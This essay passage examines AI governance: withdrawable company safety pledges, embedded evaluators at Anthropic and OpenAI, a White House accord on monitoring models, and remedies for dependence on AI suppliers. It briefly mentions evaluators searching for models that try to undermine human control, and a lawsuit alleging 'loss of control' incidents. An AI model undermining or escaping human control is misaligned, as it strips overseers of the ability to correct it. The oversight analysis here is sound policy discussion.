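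### Promises that a company can withdraw

AI leaders could reassure people by promising restraint, but on the republican view their power remains uncontrolled if they can withdraw the promise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more dangerous. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. A revision effective 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* appeared the week Anthropic was also refusing to give up its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude.

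So within a few days, Anthropic withdrew one commitment and kept another at considerable risk to its business. There is a reasonable case for withdrawing the first, since a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But nobody outside the company could have stopped it from doing so, or from giving in to the Pentagon.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. A company can also keep a promise in writing but dispute what it means. When OpenAI was accused of breaking its own safety framework, it called the wording ambiguous, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording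 was not ambiguous, but no independent body could settle the matter before the model's release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same at his company. Both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

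On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees with the redactions.

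Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also an evaluator, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

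OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine is essential, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones has an interest here because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but it also cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed.

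NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) similarly found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them, but he too thinks OpenAI has not met the commitment.

Employees' freedom to talk also affects what evaluators can learn. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. If other employees believe the two, they may tell evaluators less, even when the rules allow them to speak.

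These arrangements are worth having because a company that hides a dangerous result is now more likely to be exposed. Public criticism may also have helped METR get better terms from Anthropic. But an evaluator who finds something alarming can only report it. METR can't order either company to stop a training run, and no federal law requires them to give it access again next year.

### A morally binding accord

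On 29 September, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the one-page document. Each company agrees to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the results.

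Trump called the accord "morally binding". Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* explains that the accord has no legal weight and leaves any legislation on these steps for later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. A company can therefore choose an auditor and a test that suit it.

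The companies have since set dates for some of this. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then. The White House mentioned no penalty for missing these dates.

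The accord may already have influenced OpenAI, which described its assessors as part of how it was meeting its commitments under the accord. But Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is retreating to the accord's weaker standard, because it cited the accord and not Altman's stronger pledge. If he is right, a voluntary agreement between the government and the industry has made it easier for OpenAI to abandon a voluntary promise to the public.

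OpenAI has less choice about a lawsuit that California filed the same week the assessors were announced. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". The state may lose, but OpenAI can't choose the judge or end the case by changing its own policy.

### Exit, outside control and less dependence

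Remedies for an AI leader's power work in different ways, and each leaves part of the problem in place:

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Portable data and open formats | How long and costly it is to leave | Any terms that all suppliers impose |
| Rival suppliers | The value of the best alternative | Shared dependence on chips and data centres |
| Binding audits | What outsiders know, and whether the company can refuse an inspection | The customer's exit cost |
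| Courts | Whether the supplier has to justify its decisions | Dependence, and harm done before a ruling |
| Public compute | How much customers need private suppliers | Dependence on whoever runs the public system |

Portability would leave the supplier with much less to threaten the hospital group with, even under the same contract. In the earlier example, where moving took two years, a sudden cut-off could cost the group nearly 120. If open formats reduced the move to two months, the group would be without the service for only about one month, at a cost of roughly 5.

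Making it faster to leave a supplier helps only if customers have an alternative, which is a reason to stop a supplier from buying its last rival. Public compute, meaning data centres that a public body runs for users such as hospitals and universities, could also give a hospital somewhere to run an open-weight model. But the public body would still need chips, and outside the United States it might need the US government's permission to get them. It could also deny the hospital access, so it would have to be accountable to its users too.

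Outside control deals more directly with the republican complaint. From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. A developer can't cancel the Illinois requirement when a rival catches up. But it commissions its own auditor, so much will depend on how the law protects auditors who report unfavorable findings.

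To stop the supplier from dropping it, the hospital needs something like the neighbouring hospital's contract, which a judge can enforce. A safety audit would not provide that protection. Foreign customers may be unable to enforce such a contract against a company with no assets in their country. Portability and their own computing capacity are probably more reliable protections for them.

Some writers who apply Mann's four sources of power to AI suggest requiring several people to approve any consequential action by a military or government system, so that one leader can't act alone. 80,000 Hours proposes training AI to follow the law and auditing it for secret loyalties. These measures mainly address the risk that structural power could become force. They would do little for workers whose employers no longer need them, because they don't restore the leverage workers had from being able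 to refuse to work.

Remedies can also give power to someone worse. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. A law that creates an inspector should therefore let the companies challenge the inspector in court, and should not put the inspector under the official who commands the army's AI.

### Some capabilities are dangerous to spread

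More suppliers and more open models give more people access to capable AI, and some of them will misuse it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI often favours the attacker, particularly in biology. A new virus can spread while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and many existing viruses have no cure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that in protein research, even a very good model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Keeping the best model in responsible hands is therefore not always enough.

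The case for concentration is serious because a sole developer would face less pressure to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to dangerous tools. In its profile, 80,000 Hours acknowledges these benefits but argues that the struggle to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless. It adds that regulation and international cooperation could reduce the same dangers without giving one group control of everything.

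*Superintelligence Strategy* sensibly proposes wide access to technology that favours defence and restrictions on technology that favours catastrophic attacks. Under this rule, triage models should clearly be widely available, since a hospital that can get one from any of five suppliers endangers nobody by switching, while models that can design a deadly virus should be restricted.

Hacking tools are harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that software for finding vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders. In the example of the ten flaws, the hospital is worse off if both sides have a tool that finds five than if both have one that finds all ten, and a hospital without staff to make repairs is vulnerable either way. This is a reason to give defenders such tools first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

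Restricting a dangerous capability leaves someone with the power to decide who gets it. Putting that power under outside control is better than making the capability widely available. For example, a company can keep a virus-design model from the public while a regulator reviews the company's list of approved laboratories and a court hears appeals from those the company rejects.
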